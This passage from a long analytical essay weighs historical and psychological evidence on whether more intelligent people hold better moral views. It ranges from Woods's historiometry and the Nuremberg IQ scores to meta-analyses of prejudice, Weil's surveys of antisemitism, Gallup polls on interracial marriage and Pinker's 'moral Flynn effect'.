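Woods knew that moral standards had changed. He counted the moral grades period by period and called the older standard rough. Counting by period can show whether the grades rose over time, but not which actions deserved the low grades. The chemist Charles Browne made a related objection in 1911, when Woods was promoting "historiometry", his name for the measurement of history. Browne argued that it could never be an exact science because people in different ages weigh a person's qualities differently. The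 Romans, he said, would have stressed legal qualities, medieval people mystical ones and his own contemporaries scientific ones.

Woods also graded the royals himself, knowing their pedigrees. He was a committed eugenicist who became president of the Eugenics Research Association in 1924. He wanted to show that heredity governs both intellect and morals, and he hoped the answer would guide policy, including on self-government for the Filipinos. McCann and Fiorito report that he admitted he could not separate heredity from environment for morality, because degenerate relatives also make for a degenerate court. Yet a few pages later he put heredity's share above 50 percent. The statistician Udny Yule called Woods's dismissal of the environment "extreme and untenable".

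His work on soldiers was worse. He found that at least 72 percent of the men from one American division pictured in the *Boston Globe* had Anglo-Saxon surnames. He thought the division as a whole was unlikely to have such a high proportion, so he concluded that Anglo-Saxons were particularly heroic. He doesn't seem to have considered that a Boston newspaper might choose pictures for reasons other than heroism.

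Charles Sanders Peirce, one of the founders of modern logic, read most of the 1913 book and told Woods that he found it "perfectly convincing". The economist Scott Nearing objected that Woods had assumed, rather than shown, that when able monarchs and good times coincide, one must cause the other. Woods set out to measure morality without bias, but Peirce didn't notice that the measurement relied on the assumptions of Woods's own class and decade.

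### The intelligence of the Nuremberg defendants

Gustave Gilbert, an American army psychologist at the Nuremberg prison, tested the 21 leading Nazis on trial there with a German version of the Wechsler-Bellevue, then a standard intelligence test for adults. He left out sections that translated poorly, such as vocabulary. Famous Trials, a website on the history of trials, lists the scores, which range from 106 for Julius Streicher, who edited an antisemitic newspaper, to 143 for the banker Hjalmar Schacht. The average is 128, higher than about 97 percent of the general population would score.

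The scoring allowed for age, so a man of 68 like Schacht needed fewer correct answers than a young man to reach the same score. The test was designed for Americans and may also have been less accurate for Germans. Neither problem is large enough to mean that these men were unintelligent.

The scores show that people don't need to be stupid to take part in atrocities, but they are almost no help in judging whether intelligent Germans were more or less likely to do so. Gilbert's subjects were ministers, generals, admirals and senior officials, and the top ranks of nearly any government would probably score well above average. Even if intelligence had made Germans much less likely to support Hitler, the few able supporters would still have risen to the top of the regime, because running a ministry or a navy takes ability, and Gilbert would have found much the same scores. A useful comparison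 would need the scores of Germans with similar careers who refused to serve, and nobody tested them. Gilbert also couldn't test Hitler, Himmler or Goebbels, who were already dead.

Among the Nuremberg defendants, the eleven men sentenced to death had an average IQ of 126, the seven sent to prison 128, and the three acquitted 136. These averages differ in the direction that the tendency claim predicts, but the groups are tiny and their scores overlap heavily. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who ruled the occupied Netherlands, scored 141 and Hermann Göring scored 138, and the court sentenced both to death. The verdicts also depended on what office a man had held and how well he defended himself, and an able man might do better on both counts without having better values. German courts later convicted all three of the acquitted men: Schacht, the broadcaster Hans Fritzsche and the former chancellor Franz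 von Papen.

A verdict concerns conduct, while the question here is about moral outlook. Some defendants seem to have served the regime without much belief in its doctrine. Göring told his captors that he had joined the party because it was revolutionary, "not because of the ideological stuff". Walther Funk, the economics minister, said he should have resigned in 1938 when he saw how the Nazis were robbing Jews. Prisoners facing execution have reason to say such things, but if even some of it was true, these men are weaker evidence about what intelligent people *believe* than about what they will do for a career. Karl Dönitz, the head of the navy, is a clearer case of a hateful outlook in an intelligent man. He scored 138 and had said he would rather eat dirt than have his grandson grow up in the Jewish faith.

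### Doctors and doctorates

The evidence on lower-ranking Nazi officials covers larger groups, but it is about education instead of test scores. The historian Michael Wildt studied 221 leading officials of the Reich Security Main Office, the SS headquarters that controlled the secret police and organized much of the Holocaust. About two thirds had been to university, and about a third held doctorates, at a time when only a few percent of Germans had any higher education. Otto Rasch, who had two doctorates, commanded the SS group whose men took part in shooting more than 33,000 Jews at Babi Yar, outside Kyiv, in September 1941.

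The historian Michael Kater found that about 45 percent of German physicians joined the Nazi Party. At its largest, the party had some 8.5 million members, roughly a tenth of the population. Part of this gap arises because the party was overwhelmingly male and most doctors were men, while the population included women and children. But physicians also joined more often than lawyers or teachers did, so sex and age don't explain the whole gap.

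These figures are better evidence than the Nuremberg scores, because Kater's covers a whole profession, including the members who stayed out of the party. They count against the idea that advanced education reliably protected people from Nazism, but they are weaker evidence about intelligence. The SS deliberately recruited law graduates, and a German doctorate in law then took much less work than a modern research degree. Physicians also had a financial motive, because roughly one German doctor in six in 1933 was Jewish or of Jewish descent, and the others stood to gain their posts and patients. Medical schools also taught racial hygiene as science, so a good student would have absorbed more of it than a bad one.

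### Aaronson's wartime argument

Aaronson draws the opposite conclusion from the same period. He calls the Second World War "a gargantuan, civilization-scale test" of whether intelligence and goals are independent. He says the more moral side won, partly because its morality attracted "the smarter and more thoughtful people". He adds that the mediocre academics who became Nazis resented better colleagues such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert.

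Germany had led the world in physics and mathematics, and Hitler's government destroyed much of that lead within a few years. The mathematician David Hilbert despised the regime. Resentful, mediocre academics also had more to gain from the dismissal of their more able colleagues than those colleagues did.

But many of the people on Aaronson's list of Allied talent had no option of working for Hitler. German universities belonged to the state, and a law of April 1933 removed most Jewish scholars from them, whatever their opinions. Leo Szilard was Jewish and fled Berlin in 1933. Hans Bethe lost his post at Tübingen because his mother came from a Jewish family. Enrico Fermi was not Jewish, but he had worked under Mussolini for years and left Italy in 1938, when new racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. Their presence on the Allied side shows that persecuting people drives away talent, which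 could be true even if intelligence had no effect on morals.

The outcome of the war is also a poor measure of either side's morality or intelligence. The Allies included Stalin's Soviet Union, which had killed or imprisoned millions of its own citizens and did most of the fighting against the German army. The Allies had far more people, oil and factories too. Codebreakers such as Alan Turing helped defeat Germany, but the atomic bomb was not ready until after the German surrender. Lise Meitner, whom Aaronson names among the scientists who won the war, had refused to work on the bomb.

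Aaronson's claim that Nazi academics were mostly mediocre concerns people who could choose. He allows two exceptions, Heisenberg and Jordan. Heisenberg is a doubtful one, since he worked on uranium for the government but never joined the party, and an SS newspaper attacked him as a "white Jew" for teaching Einstein's physics. Jordan joined the party in 1933. Aaronson doesn't mention several stronger cases. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark had both won the Nobel Prize in physics before they led the campaign against "Jewish physics". Gerhard Gentzen, among the most important logicians of the twentieth century, joined the storm troopers in 1933 and the party later. Wernher von Braun, who built the first long-range ballistic missile, was an SS officer.

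It is fair to say that Lenard and Stark had become cranks by the 1930s. But if embracing Nazi physics is the proof that someone was a crank, then no Nazi physicist can count as first-rate, and the claim can't be disproved. Aaronson comes close to this reasoning when he says that Martin Heidegger, who joined the party in 1933, is exactly the sort of "philosopher" he would have expected to become a Nazi, and that the Allies had all the philosophers who wrote clearly and made sense. Many philosophers who detest Heidegger's politics consider him one of the most important thinkers of the century. Gottlob Frege, who did more than anyone to make philosophical writing clear and exact, died in 1925, before the Nazis took power, but in his diary in 1924 he wished that Jews in Germany could lose their political rights.

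A fair test would first set a standard of ability. A historian could take every professor in a field whom the 1933 law allowed to stay, rank them by the work they had published before that year, and compare how many at the top and bottom of the ranking joined the Nazi Party. Aaronson might be right, but Lenard and Stark would count against him because they did their prize-winning work long before Hitler came to power.

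## Intelligence tests and moral attitudes today

Psychologists can give people an intelligence test and ask for their opinions, so they can compare able and average people in a way that historians rarely can. Most of these studies find that people with higher scores express less prejudice. This is the best evidence for the tendency claim, but the difference is small and depends on which opinions the researchers ask about.

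### Ability, authoritarianism and prejudice

In *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), Theodor Adorno and his colleagues reported that the most ethnocentric people they studied were, on average, less intelligent than the least ethnocentric. Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues combined that result with many later ones in *The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (2015). Across 23 samples totaling 27,011 people, intelligence correlated with prejudice at −0.19, so more intelligent people tended to be somewhat less prejudiced. The correlation was negative in all but two samples. Across 67 samples totaling 84,017 people, intelligence correlated at −0.20 with right-wing attitudes, by which the researchers mostly mean attachment to tradition and resistance to social change.

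Journals tend to publish striking results, which can inflate an average. When Onraet and colleagues corrected for this, the correlation with right-wing attitudes shrank to −0.15, while the correlation with prejudice hardly changed. The results also varied between studies by more than chance would produce. In one Swedish sample of 1,946 men, the more intelligent men were *more* conservative (r = 0.18). All 23 samples on prejudice came from North America or Europe, so they cannot show whether the link exists elsewhere.

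The kind of test seems to matter too. Tests of acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary, correlated with right-wing attitudes at −0.23, but tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems correlated at only −0.13. Vocabulary depends partly on how much people have read and whom they have talked to, so some of the link may come from education and social circles. However, the two kinds of test were mostly used in different studies, which also differed in other ways.

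Adorno's team also worded every statement about authority in their questionnaire so that agreeing counted as authoritarian. People with less schooling tend to agree more readily with almost any statement, so some of the early correlations are probably too large.

### What a correlation of 0.2 means

If intelligence and tolerance correlate at 0.2, intelligence accounts for 4 percent of the variation in tolerance (0.2 squared is 0.04). Upbringing, personality, experience, measurement error and everything else account for the other 96 percent.

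Now pick two people at random. If both traits follow a bell curve, the chance that the abler person is also the more tolerant one is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π = 1/2 + 0.201/3.142 ≈ 0.56.

If two people were picked at random, the one with the higher intelligence score would be more tolerant about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Even if one scored 130 and the other 100, the higher scorer would be more tolerant only about 61 percent of the time.

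The same correlation makes more difference at the extremes. About 4 percent of people with an intelligence score of 130 would be in the least tolerant tenth of the population, compared with 9 or 10 percent of people who score 100 and 18 percent of people who score 70. A weak tendency can therefore matter to a society even though it is a poor guide to how tolerant any one person is.

The table applies the formula to the scales that Onraet and colleagues combined. Authoritarianism scales measure submission to authorities, attachment to conventions and hostility to people who break them. Ethnocentrism is prejudice against other ethnic groups in general, and dogmatism is roughly closed-mindedness.

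| Scale | Samples | People | r with intelligence | Chance that the abler of two people scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | 27 | 18,142 | −0.30 | 60% |
| Ethnocentrism | 9 | 2,673 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Dogmatism | 13 | 2,135 | −0.17 | 55% |
| Prejudice against specific groups | 14 | 24,338 | −0.16 | 55% |
| Conservatism | 27 | 63,740 | −0.13 | 54% |

### Childhood scores and adult attitudes

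A correlation between adults' test scores and their opinions does not show which came first. Deary, Batty and Gale (2008), in *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, avoided this problem by following 7,070 British people born in 1970. They took intelligence tests at age 10 and answered questions at age 30 about race, working women, traditional morality and trust in democratic politics. People who gave liberal answers on one subject tended to give them on the others, so the researchers treated the answers as signs of a single attitude. Children with higher scores grew up to be more liberal in this sense, and this was about equally true of men and women.

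The researchers call the association strong. An attitude estimated from many questions contains less random error than any one scale, which tends to raise the correlation. Onraet and colleagues list the separate correlations with racism, which are weaker: −0.23 and −0.19 for two verbal tests, −0.15 for a reasoning test and −0.12 for a memory test.

Opinions at 30 cannot have affected test scores at 10. But educated parents might have affected both, by raising children who did well on tests and teaching them to be tolerant. Educational qualifications accounted for part of the link between childhood intelligence and adult attitudes, while the social class of a person's job accounted for none of it. Able children stay in education longer, where they may learn to reason better about morality or simply absorb the views of their teachers and friends.

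Hodson and Busseri also used British cohorts in *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes* (2012). Among 15,874 people, those with lower intelligence in childhood expressed more racism as adults. Deary and his colleagues had already studied 7,070 of these people, so the study adds less new evidence than its size suggests. Hodson and Busseri found that conservative ideology largely accounted for the link, and they proposed that low ability draws people to conservative views, which make them more prejudiced. However, participants answered the questions about ideology and racism as adults, so the two could be expressions of one outlook rather than cause and effect.

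### Siblings and genetic scores

Researchers can remove the influence of the home by comparing siblings, whose parents' politics and income are the same. In *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (2024), Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues studied more than 300 families in Minnesota, some of which had adopted children. The children took IQ tests at an average age of about 15 and answered political questionnaires in their early thirties.

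Among everyone in the study, including the parents, people whose IQ was one standard deviation higher were 0.35 standard deviations further left on a combined political scale. Between siblings, the difference was 0.26. The sibling with the higher IQ also tended to be less authoritarian (by 0.35) and more socially liberal (by 0.28). Adjusting for income and years of education changed these estimates only a little, although the one for the combined scale was then no longer statistically significant. The study had just over 200 complete pairs of siblings, so the figure of 0.26 is imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.47. Edwards and colleagues also cite a study of around 700 Swedish siblings, in which the link between IQ and political values stayed about the same when siblings were compared.

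Siblings still have different friends and teachers, so Edwards and colleagues also used genetic data. Earlier research on about 250,000 people had estimated how strongly each of many small genetic differences is associated with intelligence test scores. Adding up these estimates for one person gives a polygenic score, a rough genetic prediction of that person's intelligence. Each child receives a random half of each parent's genes, so the difference between a child's score and the parents' average is due to chance, and no school or neighbourhood can have influenced it. If children who score above their parents' average are more liberal as adults, the genes or their effects are probably responsible.

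They were more liberal. Edwards and colleagues converted the result into IQ units and estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in IQ moved people 0.54 standard deviations to the left. This estimate is probably too high, because the study had only a 40 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 by this method, and a study with so little chance of detecting an effect tends to find a significant result only when chance has exaggerated it.

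The method also assumes that these genes affect politics only through intelligence, but they might also make people more open to new experiences, for example. Or intelligent people may often have had children with liberal people, so that genes for the two traits now tend to occur together. This second problem doesn't affect the ordinary comparison of siblings' IQs.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that intelligence probably has some direct effect on political beliefs, and their two methods together make that conclusion reasonable, at least for Minnesota. How the effect works is less clear. Their more intelligent participants were also further left on economic questions, whereas an earlier meta-analysis had found a very slight link between intelligence and economic conservatism (r = 0.07). Edwards and colleagues speculate that intelligent people who had moved left on social issues then adopted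 the economic views of their new allies. If they are right, intelligence led some people to left-wing economic views more through loyalty than through reasoning about economics.

### Which groups people dislike

Most prejudice scales ask about ethnic minorities, immigrants, women or gay people. *Answering unresolved questions about the relationship between cognitive ability and prejudice* (Brandt and Crawford, 2016) covers a wider range of targets. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, it used data on 5,914 Americans' attitudes to 24 groups. People with low cognitive ability scores tended to be more prejudiced against atheists, gay people and ethnic minorities. Pacific Standard's *Trump Supporters Are Prejudiced—and So Are You* lists the groups that people with high scores disliked more: Christian fundamentalists, Christians in general, big business, the military and the Tea Party,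 a conservative protest movement. Overall, low and high scorers were about equally biased.

Low-scoring Americans were more hostile towards groups that people don't choose to join, while high scorers were more hostile towards groups that people do choose. Many people would say it is worse to dislike someone for their ethnicity than for their politics, and by that standard the high scorers still had the better moral outlook. But the survey cannot show that this standard is right, and someone who thinks we should bear no ill will towards any group would judge low and high scorers about equally.

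Brandt told Medical Xpress (2016) that the study's measure of ability was essentially a vocabulary test. People who know more words may also know more about politics, which could affect whom they dislike.

Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Ability, But Not Cognitive Reflection Predicts Expressing Greater Political Animosity*, asked how people feel about groups on the other side of politics. In two national surveys of 9,035 Americans, people with higher cognitive ability were more hostile to their political opponents and more favourable to their allies, especially if they were liberals. This may be because they know more about which groups support which causes. Brandt and Crawford had used one of these surveys, so the two studies partly describe the same people. In another sample of 3,498 people, those more inclined to check their first intuitions were neither more nor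 less hostile.

However, people can dislike a group and still respect its rights. Edwards and colleagues cite *Disliked but free to speak*, a 2021 study by De Keersmaecker and others, which found that people with higher cognitive ability were more likely to support freedom of speech for groups across the political spectrum. This finding is better evidence for the tendency claim than a low score on a racism scale, because liberal sympathies alone would not lead someone to defend the free speech of conservatives. Letting opponents speak is also a liberal value in an older sense, but people of many political views accept it.

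### Principles, policies and moral foundations

Geoffrey Wodtke, a sociologist, compared what white Americans said about racial equality with the policies they supported. In *Are Smart People Less Racist?* (2016), he reports that 95 percent of high scorers on a vocabulary test supported integrated schools in principle. Only 22 percent of them supported busing, the practice of integrating schools by transporting pupils to other neighbourhoods. High scorers were no more likely than low scorers to support it.

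Wodtke suggests that able members of a privileged group are as concerned to protect its position as less able members, and are better at hiding their prejudice. That may be true of some, but people could oppose busing for other reasons, such as the long journeys, and a large minority of Black Americans opposed it too. The gap between support for integration in principle and support for busing is still a reason to be careful with questionnaires about prejudice. People can endorse integrated schools without giving anything up, and able people may be quicker to see which answer sounds respectable.

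Zakharin and Bates (2025) studied 1,320 British adults using moral foundations theory, which divides moral concern into several basic kinds. Their questionnaire covered care, equality, proportionality (the idea that people should get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. More intelligent people endorsed all six less strongly. Liberals tend to value care and equality most, so greater liberalism among more intelligent people would not fully explain the result. The lower endorsement of equality is also hard to reconcile with the Minnesota study, in which more intelligent people were more egalitarian.

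The result might mean that more intelligent people care less about morality, but there are other explanations. They may rely less on general moral feelings and think more about particular cases. They may also be less willing to agree strongly with broad statements, which would lower their scores on every moral foundation regardless of what they value.

Bostyn and colleagues (2020), in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, gave people sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save several others. Across three studies with 675 participants, intelligence had essentially no correlation with willingness to make the sacrifice (r = −0.02). A sample of that size would probably have revealed a correlation of 0.2, so the studies count against a link as large as the one between intelligence and prejudice. Philosophers still disagree about which answers to these dilemmas are right, so the studies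 can't show whether intelligence improves people's answers.

### Ability and conduct

Intelligence also predicts some kinds of behaviour, though behaviour is an uncertain guide to moral outlook. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) studied 700,514 Swedish men whose intelligence the army had tested at about age 18. Men with higher scores were less likely to have been convicted of violent crime (a standardized effect of −0.19). The effect was about half as large between full brothers (−0.10), so family background probably explains much of the link. More intelligent men may also be better at avoiding conviction or at foreseeing the consequences of violence.

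In the British cohort of 1970, people who had scored higher on intelligence tests as children were also more likely to vote (Deary, Batty and Gale, 2008, *Childhood intelligence predicts voter turnout, voting preferences, and political involvement in adulthood*). Voting may show a sense of duty, but people also vote out of self-interest or because they enjoy politics.

Onraet and colleagues cite work by Millet and Dewitte that linked higher ability with more altruism. Millet and Dewitte proposed that generosity may be a way of signalling intelligence, since able people can more easily replace what they give away. If so, a generous act is a smaller sacrifice for an able person and weaker evidence of how much that person cares about others.

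### What the scales count as good

Most of these studies measure moral outlook against present-day liberal norms. The Minnesota study scored people as more authoritarian if they agreed that obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues for children to learn, and as more socially liberal if they thought marijuana should be legal. Edwards and colleagues do not call the liberal answers correct, but Deary and colleagues come closer to doing so when they describe liberal adults as "enlightened" in their title. Their measure also included trust in the democratic political system, which may reflect how well the system has treated someone as much as that person's morals.

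The blog Nintil objects that the conservatism Onraet and colleagues measured has little to do with conservatism as conservative philosophers understand it. A follower of Edmund Burke, for example, may defend old institutions because they have survived long trial and error. This is a view about avoiding mistakes and doesn't require hostility to anybody. A scale that scores attachment to tradition as closed-mindedness may therefore count a political disagreement as a moral or intellectual fault. The objection is weaker for racism, which hardly anyone in these debates defends.

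The findings about racism are hard to interpret because almost everyone now condemns it. By 2000, when the British cohort turned 30, the country's schools, broadcasters and main political parties all officially opposed racial discrimination. Abler people might have rejected racism because they could see that the arguments for it were bad. They might also have been quicker to learn which opinions educated people respected. Both explanations predict that abler people will express less racism.

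Intelligence made no difference to how people answered sacrificial dilemmas, which fits the second explanation slightly better. No answer to these dilemmas has become the respectable one, so quick learners have little to pick up. But the dilemmas may be so hard that even very able people gain no advantage, in which case the result would fit both explanations.

Edwards and colleagues say that intelligence may change beliefs by giving people more knowledge of the facts, or by helping them identify and support prestigious opinions. They therefore refuse to judge an ideology by the intelligence of its supporters. Edwards told PsyPost that many smart people have believed ideas that are "downright stupid".

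The two explanations make different predictions about a society in which respected people favour racial hierarchy. If intelligence helps people see through bad arguments, the most intelligent members of that society should be less racist than their neighbours. If it mainly helps people learn what respected people think, the most intelligent members should be at least as racist as everyone else.

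## How era and country change what able people believe

Surveys from places where tolerance was not yet the respectable view can show whether the link between intelligence and tolerance is fixed. Few of them include an intelligence test, but many record years of schooling, which is a rough substitute because able people tend to get more of it. Schooling also matters in itself, because schools are one of the main places where people learn their society's norms.

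### Education and antisemitism in four countries

The sociologist Frederick Weil reported in 1985 that education reduced antisemitism far more in some countries and decades than in others. His *Survey Findings on Antisemitism* (1990) gives figures for the United States, West Germany, France and Austria. The table shows the percentage of people at each level of schooling who said that Jews had too much power.

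| Country and year | Did not finish secondary school | Finished secondary school | College graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1945 | 59 | 61 | 53 |
| United States, 1952 | 38 | 32 | 26 |
| United States, 1964 | 19 | 7 | 5 |
| United States, 1981 | 25 | 21 | 17 |
| West Germany, 1966 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| West Germany, 1974 | 19 | 16 | 8 |
| France, 1969 | 19 | 26 | 23 |
| Austria, 1976 | 23 | 33 | 29 |

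In 1945, American graduates were only slightly less likely than the least educated to say that Jews had too much power. By 1964, they were about a quarter as likely. West German graduates were about as likely as the least educated to agree in 1966, but less than half as likely by 1974. In France in 1969 and Austria in 1976, the least educated were the least likely to agree.

Some psychologists had thought that education makes people tolerant by changing their personalities. Data from one country cannot rule out that people with tolerant personalities seek more education. But the effect of education varied by country and decade, and Weil points out that people do not choose either to suit their personality. Differences in social class did not explain the effect either. He concludes that schools pass on a country's official culture, so education's effect on prejudice depends on that culture.

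Weil attributes the differences between countries to how long each had been a liberal democracy, how traditional it was, and how religiously diverse it was. Education had its strongest effect in the United States, an old and religiously diverse democracy, and its weakest in Austria, a new and mostly Catholic one. Four countries that differ in many other ways are too few to test this explanation well. It also fits the American figures imperfectly, because the gap between graduates and the least educated shrank from 14 points in 1964 to 8 points in 1981, even though American democracy had grown older.

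West Germany is better evidence because we can compare the same country over time. Most of its graduates in 1966 had spent at least some of their school years under the Nazis or during the war, and by 1974 younger graduates had replaced some of them. Weil suggests that a new democracy needs time to bring liberal values into its schools.

The reversals in France and Austria are less secure because they appear only on the question of whether Jews have too much power. On other questions, Austrian graduates were less likely than the least educated to doubt Jews' loyalty to the country (34 versus 42 percent), and French graduates were less likely to refuse to vote for a Jewish candidate from their own party (41 versus 51 percent). The question about power is also partly factual, and educated people may have been more willing to give any answer at all. About half of Austrians answered "don't know"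 to a similar question in 1986. It is safer to conclude that education's link with tolerance ranged from strong to absent.

Highly educated people in the same country also held different views. In a 1965 survey of 400 West German professionals, 18 percent of lawyers and 16 percent of doctors said that the national federation of Jews had too much political influence, compared with 6 percent of Protestant clergy and 3 percent of Catholic clergy. All four professions required long study, so the amount of education can't explain the difference. Weil notes that clergy may have an interest in denying that another religion is too influential. The Catholic Church also formally rejected the idea of collective Jewish guilt for Christ's death that year, so its priests had a professional norm that lawyers lacked.

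### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, studied the lasting effects of the Nazi state's effort to teach prejudice. They used surveys of about 5,300 Germans from 1996 and 2006. They counted people as committed antisemites if they strongly agreed that Jews have too much influence in the world, that Jews are partly responsible for their own persecution, and that Jews exploit their status as victims for money.

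About 4 percent of all respondents were committed antisemites by this standard, compared with about 10 percent of those born in the 1930s. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth estimate that people born in that decade were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites than everyone else. The youngest of them were about six when the Nazi regime fell, and they had lived under other governments for half a century by the time of the surveys.

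Among Germans born in the 1920s, who had more years of Nazi schooling, women were more likely than other Germans to be committed antisemites, but men were not. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war. In support, they found that fewer men of that generation had survived in places with more antisemitic activity.

Germans born in the 1930s also lived through bombing and hunger as children, which might have made them more hostile to outsiders whatever they were taught at school. But the effect was much stronger in towns that had voted heavily for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912, and hardship does not easily explain that. The local number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi Party members made no detectable difference. Voigtländer and Voth infer that schools and youth organizations were mainly responsible,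 and that they influenced children most where the adults around them were already prejudiced.

The surveys did not measure intelligence, so they can't show whether the ablest pupils absorbed the lessons best or resisted them. They do show that the teaching of an era can have effects that decades of contrary teaching do not remove. Even so, about nine in ten of those born in the 1930s were not committed antisemites when surveyed.

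### Intelligence before and after college

In a Minnesota study, *Is Progressive Ideology on the Test?*, Isen, Ludeke and colleagues (2024) measured the intelligence and schooling of 2,769 young people. They followed them from age 17 and questioned them again at 24 and 29. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*, says the questions covered subjects such as obscenity, religious authority and strict parenting.

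At 17, more intelligent pupils were no less traditional than others. Pupils who later went to a four-year university were, if anything, slightly more traditional than their classmates. Isen and colleagues suggest that conventional teenagers may be more willing to do what teachers and parents expect, which helps them get into college.

People who never attended college then became slightly more traditional in their twenties, and their intelligence had no measurable influence on the change, while those who attended college became less traditional, with the most intelligent students changing the most. This pattern was strongest among those who went on to graduate or professional school. Among 3,291 of the parents, intelligence also strongly predicted less traditional views in those who had been to college, but only weakly in those who had stopped after high school.

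This result is compatible with the other Minnesota study, by Edwards and colleagues, even though adjusting for years of education in that study barely weakened the link between IQ and liberal views. Such an adjustment normally assumes that intelligence matters equally at every level of schooling, so it would not reveal a link that exists only among people who went to college. The studies also differed in subject, since Isen and colleagues were more interested in rules of private conduct than in politics.

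These young people were not randomly assigned to college. Those who didn't go may have married and had children earlier, which could have made them more traditional, and the ablest students may have chosen more progressive colleges. Research on whether college changes people's politics has produced mixed results, according to *Gender differential effect of college on political orientation*, and some studies that controlled for students' earlier characteristics found only modest shifts. What students learn at home and at college also seems to matter. *College and the “Culture War”* reports that studying the humanities, arts or social sciences had no significant effect on moral progressivism among students from conservative homes.

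Even with these doubts, the result at age 17 is awkward for the idea that intelligence alone draws people away from traditional morality.

### Approval of interracial marriage

When the American polling company Gallup first asked about interracial marriage in 1958, 4 percent of Americans approved. In 2021, 94 percent did (Gallup, *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%*). The wording of the question changed in between. *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* (Carroll, 2007) gives the 1958 phrase as both "white and colored people" and "whites and non-whites," while recent polls ask about Black and white people. These differences in wording could not account for a 90-point rise.

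Gallup did not test anyone's intelligence, but one can estimate how much it would have mattered by using the correlation of 0.2 between intelligence and tolerance found in more recent surveys. Suppose that tolerance of interracial marriage follows a bell curve and that people approve if their tolerance is above some threshold. In 1958, 4 percent approved, which puts the threshold 1.75 standard deviations above the average person, and in 2021, 94 percent approved, which puts it 1.55 below. Opinion therefore moved by 1.75 + 1.55 = 3.3 standard deviations.

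Americans in 1958 with an intelligence score of 130, two standard deviations above average, would average 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in tolerance, with a spread of about 0.98. To approve, one of them would have to be (1.75 − 0.4)/0.98 ≈ 1.38 spreads above the group's average in tolerance, and about 8 percent would reach that level. The same steps give the other figures in the table.

| Intelligence score | 1958 | 1968 | 1997 | 2021 |
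|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 8% | 33% | 78% | 98% |
| 100 | 4% | 20% | 64% | 94% |
| 70 | 1% | 10% | 48% | 88% |

In every year, more able people are more likely to approve, so the tendency claim is true throughout this example. But a person with a score of 70 in 2021 is about ten times as likely to approve as a person with a score of 130 in 1958.

The calculation assumes that the correlation was the same in every year, that tolerance always varied by the same amount from person to person, and that people answered honestly. The first assumption is the most doubtful, because the link between education and tolerance clearly varied. But the correlation would have to be above 0.8 for the able American of 1958 to be more likely to approve than the least able one of 2021, and no survey of intelligence and prejudice has found anything close to that. If able people in 1958 were no more tolerant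 than their neighbours, the era mattered even more. Some people surely hid their real opinions from Gallup in both years, which would mean that norms changed what people were willing to say more than what they thought.

Weil's figures allow a similar comparison without assuming a bell curve or a correlation. In 1945, 53 percent of American graduates said that Jews had too much power, compared with 19 percent of Americans without a high-school diploma in 1964.

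A person's own position in society could also matter more than intelligence. In 1968, 56 percent of Black Americans approved of interracial marriage, compared with 17 percent of white Americans. That 39-point gap is much larger than the 23-point gap in the table for the same year between people with scores of 130 and 70.

### The moral Flynn effect

Intelligence might still have driven the change if the whole population became more intelligent. James Flynn showed that average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend now called the Flynn effect. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that there was also a "moral Flynn effect". The gains were largest on tests of abstract reasoning, and Pinker thought that abstract reasoning helps people step outside their own point of view and see that a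 rule favouring their group is arbitrary. Rising ability would then help explain why Western societies became less tolerant of racism, cruelty and war.

The marriage example shows roughly how large this effect could be. A gain of three points a decade from 1958 to 2021 comes to about 19 points, or 1.26 standard deviations. If each standard deviation of intelligence raises tolerance by 0.2 standard deviations, tolerance would have risen by about 0.25 standard deviations, less than a twelfth of the observed change of 3.3. That would have raised approval from 4 percent to about 7 percent.

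The explanation fails even if intelligence has a larger effect. With the probably inflated effect of 0.54 that Edwards and colleagues estimated from genetic data, approval would have reached about 14 percent. Even if tolerance had risen by one standard deviation for every standard deviation of intelligence, approval would have reached only 31 percent.

If anything, these figures err in Pinker's favor, because they assume that scores kept rising at the same rate until 2021 and that the gains were real and in the kind of ability that goes with tolerance. Vocabulary scores rose more slowly than abstract reasoning scores, but tests of acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary, had the stronger link with social attitudes in the studies that Onraet and colleagues combined.

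The ages of the people Gallup interviewed are another problem. Americans aged 50 or over in 2021 were at least 20 in 1991, when approval was only 64 percent even among adults aged 18 to 29. By 2021, 91 percent of Americans aged 50 or over approved, so at least roughly a quarter of them must have changed their minds as adults. The Flynn effect mainly makes each generation score higher than the one before, and it does not make people much more intelligent at 55 than they were at 25.

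Pinker can reply that a small rise in everyone's ability could have a large effect on a society. A more able public might produce better books, speeches and laws, which would then influence people whose own reasoning had not improved. That is possible, but the correlation between individuals' intelligence and their attitudes is no longer evidence for it. Pinker would need to show that societies whose test scores rose faster also changed their morals sooner, after allowing for wealth, schooling and political freedom, which tend to rise along with scores.

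### Following norms and following arguments

An era may change what able people believe through the political messages they receive. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that ordinary people form opinions largely from the messages of politicians, journalists and experts. People who pay close attention to politics receive more of these messages, and they accept the ones that fit their existing beliefs.

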